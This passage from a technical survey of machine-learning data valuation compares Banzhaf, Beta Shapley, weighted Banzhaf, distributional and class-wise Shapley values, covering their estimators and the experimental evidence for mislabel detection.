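- The Banzhaf value has $p_s=\binom{N-1}{s}/2^{N-1}$. Every subset counts equally, so the sizes with the most subsets dominate. With 1,000 training points, 95% of the weight falls on subsets of about 470 to 530 points.
- Leave-one-out (LOO) has $p_{N-1}=1$ and ignores all smaller subsets.

### Payments and rankings without the efficiency axiom

Suppose three training points are identical, and any one of them is enough for a utility of 1. Each point adds 1 to the empty set and nothing to any other subset, so its value is $p_0$.

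| | Weights on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | Value of each point | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| LOO | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a buyer pays 900 euros for the model, each owner receives 300 under Shapley values, 225 under Banzhaf values, and nothing under LOO. The Banzhaf payments leave 225 euros undistributed. They can also add up to more than the buyer paid. If the utility is 1 only when at least two of the three points are present, each Banzhaf value is 1/2, so the payments total 1,350 euros.

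A common remedy, mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, is to divide the Banzhaf values by their sum. Both examples then give 300 euros each. But the divisor depends on the utility, so the rescaled values no longer satisfy linearity, and values for separate validation examples no longer average to the value for the whole validation set. The remedy also fails when the sum is zero, as it is for LOO here.

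The efficiency axiom matters much less for cleaning data, which requires only the order of the values. But changing the weights can change that order. In the earlier example with duplicates $a$ and $b$ and a different point $c$, Shapley and Banzhaf both give values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, but LOO ranks $c$ first. With a third copy, the Shapley value of each copy falls to 0.2, level with $c$, and its Banzhaf value falls to 0.15, below $c$.

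Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), use a stricter definition of semivalue, which also requires that adding a point that never affects any utility leaves the other values unchanged. Every weighting that satisfies this definition can be produced by drawing a probability $t$ from some fixed distribution and then including each of the other points independently with probability $t$. The Banzhaf value always uses $t=1/2$ and LOO uses $t=1$, while the Shapley value draws $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. δ-Shapley's weighting cannot be produced this way, because it ignores all subset sizes outside a band.

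### Beta Shapley

Kwon and Zou draw $t$ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. This gives the weights

$$p_s=\binom{N-1}{s}\frac{B(s+\beta,\;N-1-s+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which is easy to compute. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. Increasing $\alpha$ moves weight to small subsets, and increasing $\beta$ moves it to large ones, towards LOO. With 200 training points, the average subset has 12 points under Beta(16,1), 40 under Beta(4,1), 100 under the Shapley value and 187 under Beta(1,16).

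Kwon and Zou favour small subsets because they expect contributions to large ones to be mostly noise. This noise comes from which other points happened to be collected, not from random training. They prove that, for sizes well below $\sqrt N$, the variance of $\phi_i^s$ over different samples of those points is approximately $(s+1)^2\zeta/N$, where $\zeta$ measures how much one other point affects the marginal contribution. Meanwhile, the contribution itself usually shrinks as the subset grows.

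The theorem alone does not show that noise grows relative to the signal. One point among many has less effect, so $\zeta$ may also shrink as $s$ grows. The simulations are more convincing. With 500 synthetic points, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as subset size grew, for both regression and classification. In another test, Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 points. Correct and mislabelled points had clearly different average contributions to small subsets, but the two groups overlapped for subsets of more than about 150 points.

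The Beta Shapley algorithm estimates a point's value by repeatedly drawing a size uniformly and a random subset of that size, training with and without the point, and multiplying the difference by $Np_s$. It stops when ten parallel estimates agree closely. This is simple but wasteful. For example, for Beta(16,1) with 200 points, about 70% of the draws get less than a tenth of the average weight. Drawing sizes in proportion to $p_s$ would also be unbiased, and most of the models would be much quicker to train. The estimator in *One Sample Fits All* also works for the Beta family.

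Kwon and Zou tested mislabel detection on 15 datasets with 200 training points each, using logistic regression. They flipped 10% of the labels in both the training and validation sets, split the points' values into two clusters, and flagged every point whose value was below the average of the lower cluster. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the datasets. F1 combines the share of flagged points that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled points that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

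| Value | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Contribution to single-point subsets only | 0.442 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.409 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.228 |
| LOO | 0.178 |

Beta(16,1) did better than Data Shapley on 13 of the 15 datasets. Even a value based only on how a point helps one other point did better than Data Shapley on average. Confident learning, a method designed to find label errors, scored 0.42.

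Kwon and Zou also looked for real label errors in the ten most easily confused pairs of classes in the CIFAR100 test images. Beta(16,1) did best of the data values, but its F1 was only 0.225. On three pairs of tree species, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.273 for confident learning.

In another experiment, they started with ten random points and added the rest from the highest value down. Accuracy rose fastest with Beta(16,1). When they instead removed points from the full dataset, starting with the lowest values, Data Shapley did slightly better than the other methods. They attribute this to removal starting from a large dataset, where contributions to large subsets matter more. By that argument, LOO should be best for the first removal, but it did poorly because its values are so small and noisy.

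### Noisy scores and the safety margin

Lionel Penrose introduced the Banzhaf value in 1946 to measure voting power, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) applied it to training data to deal with a different kind of noise, the randomness of training.

They valued 20 CIFAR10 images, five of them mislabelled, with a neural network and five random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for LOO, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Only the seed varied, so the runs presumably used the same sampled subsets. If so, shared sampling errors would also make the rankings agree, and 0.856 may overstate the stability of the Banzhaf values. A high correlation also doesn't show that the values are accurate, since ranking the images by file name would give a correlation of 1.

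Wang and Jia define a safety margin to measure how much noise a ranking can survive. Take two points $i$ and $j$, and suppose that replacing $j$ with $i$ raises the average utility by at least $\tau$ at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that could reverse the order of such a pair. They treat the utilities of all $2^N$ subsets as one long vector and measure the length of the change. The margins are

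$$\text{LOO: }\tau,\qquad \text{Shapley: }\frac{\tau(N-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{N-2}\binom{N-2}{k}^{-1}}},\qquad \text{Banzhaf: }\tau\,2^{N/2-1}.$$

With 20 points, these are $\tau$, $13\tau$ and $512\tau$. (With the usual Euclidean length, all three should be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$. For LOO, shifting two utilities by $\tau/2$ each is enough to produce a tie. The comparison stays the same.)

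No semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. For any semivalue, the difference $\phi_i-\phi_j$ is a weighted average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})$ over all subsets $S$ without the two points. The most damaging change to $v$ concentrates on the subsets with the largest weights. Banzhaf weights all subsets equally, which minimizes the sum of the squared weights and leaves no subset especially sensitive to changes. The Shapley value puts $1/N$ of its weight on the empty set alone, so an unlucky training run on $\{i\}$ affects the value of $i$ far more than one on a typical subset.

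The exponential growth of the margin is less impressive than it looks, because the noise vector also gets longer as the number of subsets grows. If each of the $2^{20}$ scores has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise vector has a length of about $1{,}024\sigma$, and even the Banzhaf guarantee applies only if $\sigma$ is below about a third of $\tau$. Real noise is unlikely to point in the worst possible direction, but the weights still affect how much it changes the values. In this example, independent noise gives the difference between two exact values a standard deviation of $1.4\sigma$ for LOO, $0.11\sigma$ for Shapley and $0.003\sigma$ for Banzhaf. The Banzhaf figure requires training on about half a million subsets. An estimate from a few thousand models averages only that many noisy scores, so less of the noise cancels out.

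The definition also assumes that two points differ by at least $\tau$ at every subset size, but Kwon and Zou found that good and bad points barely differ in large subsets. Data Banzhaf reduces the effect of training noise, but for a large dataset its values depend almost entirely on subsets containing about half the data, where the differences between points may already be small.

### Every model informs every point

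Data Banzhaf has a more practical advantage in its estimator, which Wang and Jia call maximum sample reuse. The algorithm includes each training point with probability 1/2 to form a random subset, trains a model and records its score. After $m$ models, the estimate for point $i$ is

$$\hat\phi_i=\text{average score with }i-\text{average score without }i.$$

In the duplicate example, the four subsets that contain $a$ have an average score of 0.7, and the four without it average 0.4. The difference, 0.3, is the Banzhaf value of $a$. The same calculation for $c$ gives 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.2.

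Maximum sample reuse needs a number of trainings proportional to $\log(N)/\varepsilon^2$ to keep the largest error below $\varepsilon$. Training separate pairs of models for each point takes $N$ times as many. To keep the length of the whole error vector below a fixed bound, maximum sample reuse needs on the order of $N\log N$ trainings. Wang and Jia prove that every estimator needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ trainings to keep the largest error below $\varepsilon$.

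Like group testing, this method averages whole scores instead of small differences, but the scores vary little because random halves of a dataset usually perform similarly. If their standard deviation is 0.02, 1,600 models give every value a standard error of about 0.001. Group testing needed 2.7 million models in the earlier rough calculation. However, Banzhaf values may be smaller than Shapley values. If a point's contribution fell as $1/k$ with subset size $k$ in a dataset of 1,000 points, the same relative accuracy would take about 14 times as many models, or 22,400.

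*Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) instead fits a regression to the scores, because Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the utility when every subset counts equally. For a fixed accuracy, its error guarantee requires on the order of $N\log N$ trainings. Regression can help because it accounts for the other points in each subset, whereas their effects add noise to a simple average.

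Wang and Jia compared the values on 13 datasets, using neural networks. When they used the values as sampling weights during training, Data Banzhaf was best or tied for best on 11 datasets. Its average accuracy over all 13 was about 0.8 percentage points higher than with Data Shapley and 1.6 points higher than with equal weights.

The results for finding flipped labels do not support the paper's claim that Data Banzhaf performs best overall. It had the highest F1 on only six of the 13 datasets, and its average F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Data Shapley. Data Banzhaf did better than Data Shapley on CIFAR10 (0.22 against 0.15) but much worse on a fraud dataset (0.47 against 0.65). Since 10% of the labels were wrong and each method flagged 10% of the points, random guessing would score about 0.1.

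### Banzhaf values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

For KNN classifiers, Zhang and colleagues developed algorithms that compute exact Banzhaf values without sampling. The algorithms use the hard-label utility, which measures only whether the prediction is right. A point's value is the number of subsets in which adding it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse, divided by $2^{N-1}$. Because nearer points never have less weight, a correctly labelled point can only help the prediction and a wrongly labelled one can only harm it.

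Their example has four training points and $K=2$. The classifier is right only if the correct votes outweigh the wrong ones. The table also lists the Shapley values for the same utility.

| Point | Vote | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | correct, weight 3 | 0.875 | 0.917 |
| 2 | wrong, weight 2 | −0.125 | −0.083 |
| 3 | correct, weight 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 (farthest) | wrong, weight 1 | −0.125 | −0.083 |

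Point 3 changes the prediction only when it joins the empty set, which has weight 1/4 under Shapley and 1/8 under Banzhaf.

The algorithms count subsets by their total vote instead of listing them. Their running time is proportional to $WKN^2$ with weighted votes, where $W$ is the largest possible total weight of $K$ neighbours, and to $K^2N$ without weights. The unweighted algorithm builds one set of tables for the points nearer than $i$ and another for those farther away, then combines them to value $i$. When $i$ pushes out the farthest neighbour, only that neighbour's label matters, so the tables don't need to identify the point. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is #P-hard, so fast exact algorithms are unlikely for arbitrary weights.

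In ten hours per validation example, the unweighted algorithm could handle a million points and the weighted one 10,000. The hard-label Shapley algorithms could not finish with 10,000 points in that time. Lyu and Peng have since removed a factor of $N$ from hard-label Shapley computation, so this advantage may no longer exist. Soft-label KNN-Shapley, which uses the share of correct votes, was faster than any of these algorithms.

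The Banzhaf weighting makes distant points almost irrelevant. With $K=5$ and no weights, the 20th nearest point can enter the neighbourhood only if at most four of the 19 nearer points are present. The probability of this is 25% under Shapley and about 1% under Banzhaf. For the 50th nearest point, it is 10% under Shapley and less than one in a billion under Banzhaf. This explains why the original points kept their Banzhaf values but lost some of their Shapley value when Zhang and colleagues added noise to a distant corner of their small dataset.

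Ignoring distant points is less helpful for finding labelling errors, because a mislabelled point gets a value near zero unless a validation example is close to it. Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in 12 datasets. On CIFAR10, soft-label KNN-Shapley had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.09 for weighted Banzhaf-based KNN values. On the fraud dataset, the scores were 0.52 and 0.18. Most of the gap comes from the hard-label utility, since hard-label Shapley values scored only 0.18 on CIFAR10 and 0.24 on the fraud dataset. A wrong label rarely changes a prediction when most of its neighbours outvote it, so the hard-label utility barely lowers the point's value.

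The Banzhaf ranking can still be useful to an expert with time to check only a few labels, who may prefer the points that change predictions even if fewer of them are random errors. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels of the lowest-valued points, the first flips chosen by Banzhaf values improved accuracy significantly, while those chosen by soft-label Shapley often made no difference.

### Weighted Banzhaf values

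Li and Yu generalize Data Banzhaf by including each of the other points with a probability $w$ that need not be 1/2. With $w=0.05$ and 1,000 points, the average subset has about 50 points. Setting $w=1$ gives LOO, and setting $w=0$ gives only the value a point adds to the empty set.

Maximum sample reuse works for every $w$ strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm includes each point in a subset with probability $w$ and again subtracts the average score without the point from the average with it. Wang and Jia had stated that only the plain Banzhaf value allows such an estimator, but this family is a counterexample. A small $w$ needs more models, because few of them contain any given point. If scores vary equally, $w=0.05$ takes about five times as many models as $w=1/2$ for the same standard error, but each trains on a tenth as much data.

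To find the most stable weighting, Li and Yu model the noise in a subset's score as a product of independent random factors, one for each training point. A point supplies one factor if it is in the subset and a different one if it is not. Let $a$ be the variance of the factor for an absent point, $b$ the variance for a present point, and $c$ their covariance. If $c$ is smaller than both variances, the semivalue that best limits worst-case uncertainty is the weighted Banzhaf value with

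$$w^*=\frac{a-c}{a+b-2c}.$$

If $a=b$, this gives the plain Banzhaf value. If present points carry more noise, larger subsets have noisier scores and $w^*$ falls below 1/2. In simulations with noise of this form, the formula predicted the most stable value well. Li and Yu also fitted it to real training noise with ten training points, and got $w^*$ of about 0.53 for two datasets. But the fit requires the covariance of all $2^N$ subset scores, so it cannot be done for a dataset of ordinary size.

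They therefore also tried 21 values of $w$ on 20 datasets with 1,000 or 2,000 training points. They flipped 20% of the labels and flagged the lowest-valued 20% of points as mislabeled, so random guessing would get an F1 of about 0.2. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Most stable $w$ | Best $w$ for finding errors | F1, best $w$ | F1, plain Banzhaf | F1, Beta(16,1) | F1, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
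| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| pendigits | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Average of all 20 | | | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Plain Banzhaf gave the most stable ranking on only one dataset and was best at finding errors on only one other. No dataset had the same best $w$ for both purposes. On 2dplanes, the most stable ranking came from subsets with 80% of the data, while the best ranking for finding errors came from subsets with 5%. Choosing a weighting for stability can therefore make the ranking worse at finding errors.

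The most stable $w$ was below 1/2 on 16 of the 20 datasets, even though Covert and colleagues found that training noise is usually largest in small subsets, which should favour a larger $w$. A smaller $w$ was probably more stable because points also differ more in small subsets, and a ranking is stable when these differences are large compared with the noise. The formula for $w^*$ accounts for the noise but not for the differences.

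These results somewhat exaggerate the benefit of weighted Banzhaf values. Li and Yu chose the best $w$ for each dataset after seeing the results, using the known errors. They also gave every sampling estimator 400,000 model evaluations. For 1,000 points, this allows 400 random orders for Shapley values and 200 pairs of models per point for Beta values, while maximum sample reuse applies all 400,000 scores to every point. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor estimates of the Shapley and Beta values rather than the values themselves. Still, $w=0.05$ was best for finding errors on 13 of the 20 datasets, which fits Kwon and Zou's preference for small subsets.

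The utility also affects the choice of semivalue. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025) found that some semivalues produce rankings that are more sensitive to a change of utility than others. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) treats the freedom to choose the utility as an opportunity for manipulation.

A practical way to choose $w$ for data cleaning would be to flip a few labels at random and see which setting detects them best. But this would tune the weighting to random errors, and real mistakes often involve classes that are easy to confuse.

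## Values for a data distribution and for individual classes

Changing the weights on subset sizes does not change the players, which are the points of one training set, or the utility, which is the model's overall performance. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) replaces the fixed training set with a random one. *CS-Shapley* (Schoch, Xu and Ji, 2022) keeps the fixed training set but changes the utility so that accuracy on a point's own class counts for more than accuracy on the other classes.

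### A point's average value across datasets

If a seller values a record within the seller's own data, the result may say little about its worth to a buyer with different data. Adding one new record also means, in principle, recomputing every value. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore assume that examples come from a distribution $P$. They define the distributional Shapley value of a point $z$ as its expected Data Shapley value in a dataset of size $m$ whose other points are random draws from $P$:

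$$\nu(z)=\mathbb{E}_{B\sim P^{m-1}}\bigl[\phi_z(B\cup\{z\})\bigr]=\frac1m\sum_{s=0}^{m-1}\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P^{s}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The second form follows because any subset of a random sample, chosen without looking at the data, is also a random sample. To estimate the value, we can draw a size $s$, draw $s$ examples, and measure what $z$ adds to them. Since $z$ doesn't have to belong to any dataset, the definition also covers points that nobody has collected yet.

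Estimating an average gives a simple example. Suppose the data are single numbers with variance 1, and the utility is 1 minus the squared error of the sample mean (0 for the empty set). For a point at distance $d$ from the true mean,

$$\nu(z)=\frac1m\left[1-\frac1m+(1-d^2)\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{m^2}\right)\right].$$

With $m=100$, a point at the mean is worth 0.026, a point one standard deviation away is worth 0.0099, and a point two standard deviations away is worth −0.039. The first term of the series, which measures what a point adds to the empty set, accounts for 61% of the difference in value between any two points.

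Similar points get similar values if the utility is stable enough. If replacing one point in a dataset of size $k$ with another at distance $d$ changes the utility by at most $cd/k$, the distributional values of the two points differ by at most $cd(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m)/m$. Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that, with the utility held fixed, a change of distribution changes a point's value by at most about $2cW$, where $W$ is the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

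The bound for a change of distribution is weak because the average value shrinks as $m$ grows, but the bound doesn't. With $m=1{,}000$ and a utility between 0 and 1, the average value is at most 0.001, so the theorem guarantees little unless $cW$ is well below 0.0005. Real values may be much more stable than the bound implies.

### Sampling from the distribution

The basic algorithm, $\mathcal{D}$-Shapley, repeats three steps:

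1. Draw a size from 0 to $m-1$ and a random dataset $S$ of that size.
2. Train one model on $S$, and one on $S\cup\{z\}$ for each point $z$ to be valued.
3. Credit each point with the change in score, and update its average.

Valuing 1,000 points takes 1,001 trainings per round, about as many as one complete random order in permutation sampling. Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The first, like δ-Shapley, relies on stability to sample large datasets less often. It draws size $k$ (counting $z$) with probability proportional to $1/k$ and rescales the credits to keep them unbiased. With $m=1{,}000$, this reduces the average size of $S$ from 500 to about 133. The second values only a random fraction of the points and trains a regression model to predict the other points' values from their features. This model can also value new points quickly but, like TrELS, is least reliable for unfamiliar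 ones.

Nobody can draw unlimited data from $P$, so the algorithm samples from a large database. For stable utilities, the database needs to exceed $m$ by only a logarithmic factor. In tests on UK Biobank patients and census income records, removing the highest-valued points sharply reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, even with the most aggressive use of either shortcut. Combining the two shortcuts made the computation 500 times faster, and Ghorbani and colleagues used this version to value 50,000 CIFAR10 images.

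They also tested whether a data broker could use the values as prices. On four datasets, each buyer held 100 or 500 points and the broker offered the same number. The broker's ranking generally agreed well with the buyers' own TMC-Shapley values, although the rank correlation was sometimes only about 0.6. The two sides agreed more closely on the total value of the data. The test was favourable because the buyers' points came from the same dataset as the broker's.

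A broker would also need different price lists for buyers with different amounts of data, because average values fall roughly as $1/m$. The broker can compute these lists from the same samples by leaving out the larger datasets. The prices also don't account for overlap within the data on sale. Two identical records each get their full value, although the second may add little once the buyer has the first.

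### Formulas for linear regression

For some models, there is no need to train on random datasets at all. Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2020), in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*, derived formulas for linear regression, where the utility is a constant minus the expected squared error. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the value of a point is, apart from a constant shared by all points,

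$$\nu=-\frac1m\sum_{j=q}^{m}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{j-1}{j-p}\cdot\frac{d^2e^2+T_j\sigma^2}{(d^2+T_j)^2}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the number of input features, and $q$ is the smallest dataset size included, which is at least $p+3$. The point's error $e$ is the gap between its output and the true regression line, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of such errors. The distance $d$ measures how unusual the point's inputs are, relative to the spread of the data. The formula depends on the random dataset only through $T_j$, which follows a chi-squared distribution with $j-p+1$ degrees of freedom, so the program can draw a single number instead of drawing a dataset and fitting a model, as $\mathcal{D}$-Shapley does. With $T$ samples per size, this reduces the computation from the order of $mTp^3$ to $mT+p^3$.

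A more general version of the formula, which doesn't require normal inputs, shows when a point helps. Once a dataset is large enough to count, adding the point lowers the expected test error if

$$e^2<(2+h)\sigma^2,$$

where $h$ measures how unusual the point's inputs are compared with that dataset. In large datasets $h$ is usually close to zero, so the limit is about 1.4 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about 16% of perfectly genuine points exceed it. A negative contribution is therefore weak evidence that a record is wrong.

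For binary classification with 1,000 points and 30 features, Kwon and colleagues cut the computing time from 7,016 seconds with $\mathcal{D}$-Shapley to 2.6, a speedup of about 2,700 times. For 200 points from four regression datasets, the speedup was 33 to 61 times. Valuing half a million points with 1,000 features took around 5.3 hours for regression and 30 minutes for classification. The classification times overstate the improvement, because the fast method doesn't estimate the value for accuracy. It turns logistic regression into a weighted linear regression and calculates a lower bound on the value for that regression. Even so, when Kwon and colleagues added points from the highest value down, the resulting models did about as well as with $\mathcal{D}$-Shapley, and sometimes better. For image networks, they kept the early layers fixed and valued data only for the last one, so these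 values, like KNN-Shapley's, don't measure how the data help train the earlier layers.

They also extended the definition to sets of points, which addresses the problem of overlap. In one example, the task is to estimate a probability density by placing a block of fixed width on each data point. Two points closer together than that width are worth less as a set than two points farther apart.

### How much a value varies

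A point's expected value doesn't show how much its value varies from one dataset to another. *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calculates confidence intervals for this variation, which comes from redrawing the other points and not from randomness in training.

Wu and colleagues' method uses U-statistics, which average a function over all subsets of a given size in a random sample. The sample variance, for example, is the average of $(x-y)^2/2$ over all pairs of observations. A point's average marginal contribution to subsets of size $s$ is also a U-statistic, and the Data Shapley value averages these contributions over all sizes. Classical theory assumes a fixed subset size, but here the sizes grow with the dataset, so they use a newer theory of "infinite-order" U-statistics. They prove that the sampled estimate approaches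 a normal distribution as the dataset grows.

An estimate of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.0015, for example, has a 95% interval from about −0.001 to 0.005. The point might therefore be harmful in another dataset from the same source. Wu and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the variance, Double Monte Carlo and Pick-and-Freeze. Double Monte Carlo can be more accurate but needs more computation.

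The proof makes much the same stability assumption as the proof for δ-Shapley. This assumption fits a smooth loss better than it fits accuracy, which can change abruptly when one example moves the boundary between classes.

In some markets the participants' data change as well. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider hospitals that each provide a fresh random batch of 500 patient records for every query. Each round is an ordinary game, but a hospital's Shapley value differs between rounds, so they estimate its mean and variance. In their small example with three participants and two rounds, the estimated values are 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 in the first round and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 in the second. The third participant has both the highest mean, 3.5, and the highest variance, 2.0. Part of this variance is sampling error, because each estimate uses only two random orders. More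 orders per round would reduce that error, while more rounds would mainly make the mean more reliable.

If ten participants each provide a fresh batch of 1,000 records in each of 200 rounds, they supply two million records. Jia and Pei propose collecting one pool of 5,000 records from each participant and resampling from it, which requires only 50,000 records. They tested this on white wines divided among ten participants by alcohol content, with a limit of 2,500 records in total, which allowed only four rounds of fresh batches. With 100 random orders per round, the variance of the estimated means was 351 millionths for fresh batches, compared with 32 millionths for 50 rounds of resampling from a pool and 15 millionths for 200 rounds.

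Resampling cannot replace new data indefinitely. With 1,000 orders per round, increasing the pooled rounds from 50 to 200 brought no improvement because every round reused the same records. When the number of records was not limited, the variance of 200 pooled rounds was almost six times that of 200 rounds of fresh batches. The pooled variance also omits differences between pools, so it can make a participant's value look more stable than it is. A version that takes larger samples from participants with more varied data gave less stable means than the simple pool in all four comparisons where records were limited.

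### Helping one class and harming another

Overall accuracy can hide opposite effects on different classes. Schoch and colleagues found two training images of the same class that changed overall accuracy by the same amount, although one improved accuracy on their own class and the other reduced it. They suggest giving a lower value to a point that harms its own class, because it may be mislabelled or otherwise noisy.

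This can happen in logistic regression when an outlier tilts the boundary between the classes. The model then misses some examples of the outlier's class but makes fewer mistakes on the other class. It cannot happen in an unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier, where a new point can only add a vote for its own class or push out a more distant neighbour.

For a point of class $y$, let $a_y(S)$ be the number of correct predictions on validation examples of class $y$, divided by the size of the whole validation set. Let $a_{-y}(S)$ be the same for all the other classes, so that the two add up to overall accuracy. The class-wise utility is

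$$v_y(S)=a_y(S)\,e^{a_{-y}(S)}.$$

Suppose points $i$ and $j$ both belong to class $y$ and both raise overall accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72:

| Training set | Own class | Other class | Overall accuracy | Class-wise utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.497 |
| $S$ with $i$ | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.534 |
| $S$ with $j$ | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.487 |

Point $i$ now contributes 0.037 and point $j$ contributes −0.009. (NASH, the method for choosing training subsets, divides the utility further, by validation example.)

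Schoch and colleagues prove that two conditions lead to this formula. Accuracy on the point's own class must take priority, and the utility must combine in a particular way when we divide the validation set into parts. But the conditions allow any base greater than 1 in place of $e$, and the base determines how much the other classes matter. The formula also behaves oddly for rare classes. If a class makes up 0.5% of the validation set, $a_y$ is at most 0.005, and gaining one correct prediction in that class can outweigh losing about 200 correct predictions in the other classes.

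The algorithm values one class at a time. It draws a random subset of the other classes' points as a background, adds the points of class $y$ in random order, and credits each added point with the resulting change in $v_y$. It averages these credits over 500 backgrounds, then rescales them to satisfy the efficiency axiom. The background includes each of the other classes' points with probability 1/2, as in Data Banzhaf, so the method combines Shapley weights within the class with Banzhaf weights outside it.

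### What the replication found

Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, repeated the experiments on the same nine datasets and four types of model. They ran each experiment 20 times and added Data Banzhaf to the comparison. The table gives results for values computed with logistic regression.

| Test | Schoch and colleagues | Semmler and de Benito Delgado |
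|---|---|---|
| Removing the most valuable points | Class-wise values best on 8 of 9 datasets | Data Banzhaf better on 8 of 9, class-wise values best on Covertype |
| Finding wrong labels | Class-wise values best on 7 of 9 | TMC-Shapley as good or better on most, class-wise values clearly best on Click and Covertype |
| Using the values for a neural network | Accuracy fell in a similar pattern | Partly confirmed, with Data Banzhaf better on 8 of 9 |
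| Using the values for boosted trees | Values generally transferred between models | No method worked on 5 of 9 |

Several datasets did contain many points that raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on their own class. In some datasets, the number of these points was as high as 40% of the number that improved both. However, class-wise values did not clearly work better on the datasets with more of these points, so the new utility may not explain their good results.

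The advantage on unbalanced data also has some support, but from only two datasets. In Click, 95.5% of the examples belong to one class, and the seven classes of Covertype range from 0.5% to 49% of the data. On Click, however, only Data Banzhaf succeeded in the removal test. Semmler and de Benito Delgado still recommend class-wise values for finding corrupted labels in general. Their results support this choice over Data Banzhaf, which did poorly at the task, but not over TMC-Shapley. The original lead over TMC-Shapley was also small, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.67 against 0.65 for logistic regression.

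Sampling error makes all these comparisons less certain. No points were consistently among the most valuable across the 20 runs of TMC-Shapley or Beta Shapley. The data splits were fixed and logistic regression gives the same model each time, so the changes came from using too few samples. Data Banzhaf did better at removal with about a hundredth as many model evaluations, partly because of maximum sample reuse. A class-wise version of Data Banzhaf could also reuse models, since each model's accuracy can be measured on every class. Semmler and de Benito Delgado mention this combination but did not test it.

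## Fairness under approximation, copying and splitting

The Shapley axioms hold for exact values in a fixed game. In practice, the values are estimates, and data owners who expect payment have reasons to change the game, such as by copying records or opening extra accounts. Researchers have proposed separate remedies for these problems. They also use "fairness" in a different sense, to refer to the treatment of the people a trained model makes decisions about.

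### Equal points, unequal estimates

Two identical records have the same Shapley value, but a sampler adds them to different random subsets and usually gives them different estimates. If payments follow the estimates, two patients with the same record receive different amounts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, relax the axioms enough for estimates to satisfy them. They allow the estimate of each value $\phi_i$ a margin of error of $\varepsilon_1|\phi_i|+\varepsilon_2$ and set three conditions:

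- A point whose true value is zero must get an estimate within $\varepsilon_2$ of zero.
- The estimates of two points with equal values may differ by at most the sum of their margins.
- If point $i$ never helps less than point $j$ and sometimes helps more, its estimate may fall below that of $j$ by less than the sum of their margins.

Estimates are "probably approximately Shapley fair" if all three conditions hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

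To measure how close an estimate is to meeting them, Zhou and colleagues define a fidelity score, which is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$f_i=\frac{(|\phi_i|+\xi)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)},\qquad \xi=\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}.$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, the estimate falls outside its margin with probability at most $1/(\varepsilon_1^2f_i)$. All three conditions hold if every estimate stays within its margin, so summing this bound over $N$ points gives $\delta=N/(\varepsilon_1^2f_{\min})$, where $f_{\min}$ is the lowest score.

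This guarantee requires a very large number of samples. For example, if one of 100 points has a value of 0.004 and marginal contributions with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $\xi=0.001$, each sample adds 0.01 to that point's score. With $\varepsilon_1=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the lowest score has to reach 8,000, so this point alone needs 800,000 samples. The score is more useful for choosing which point to sample next.

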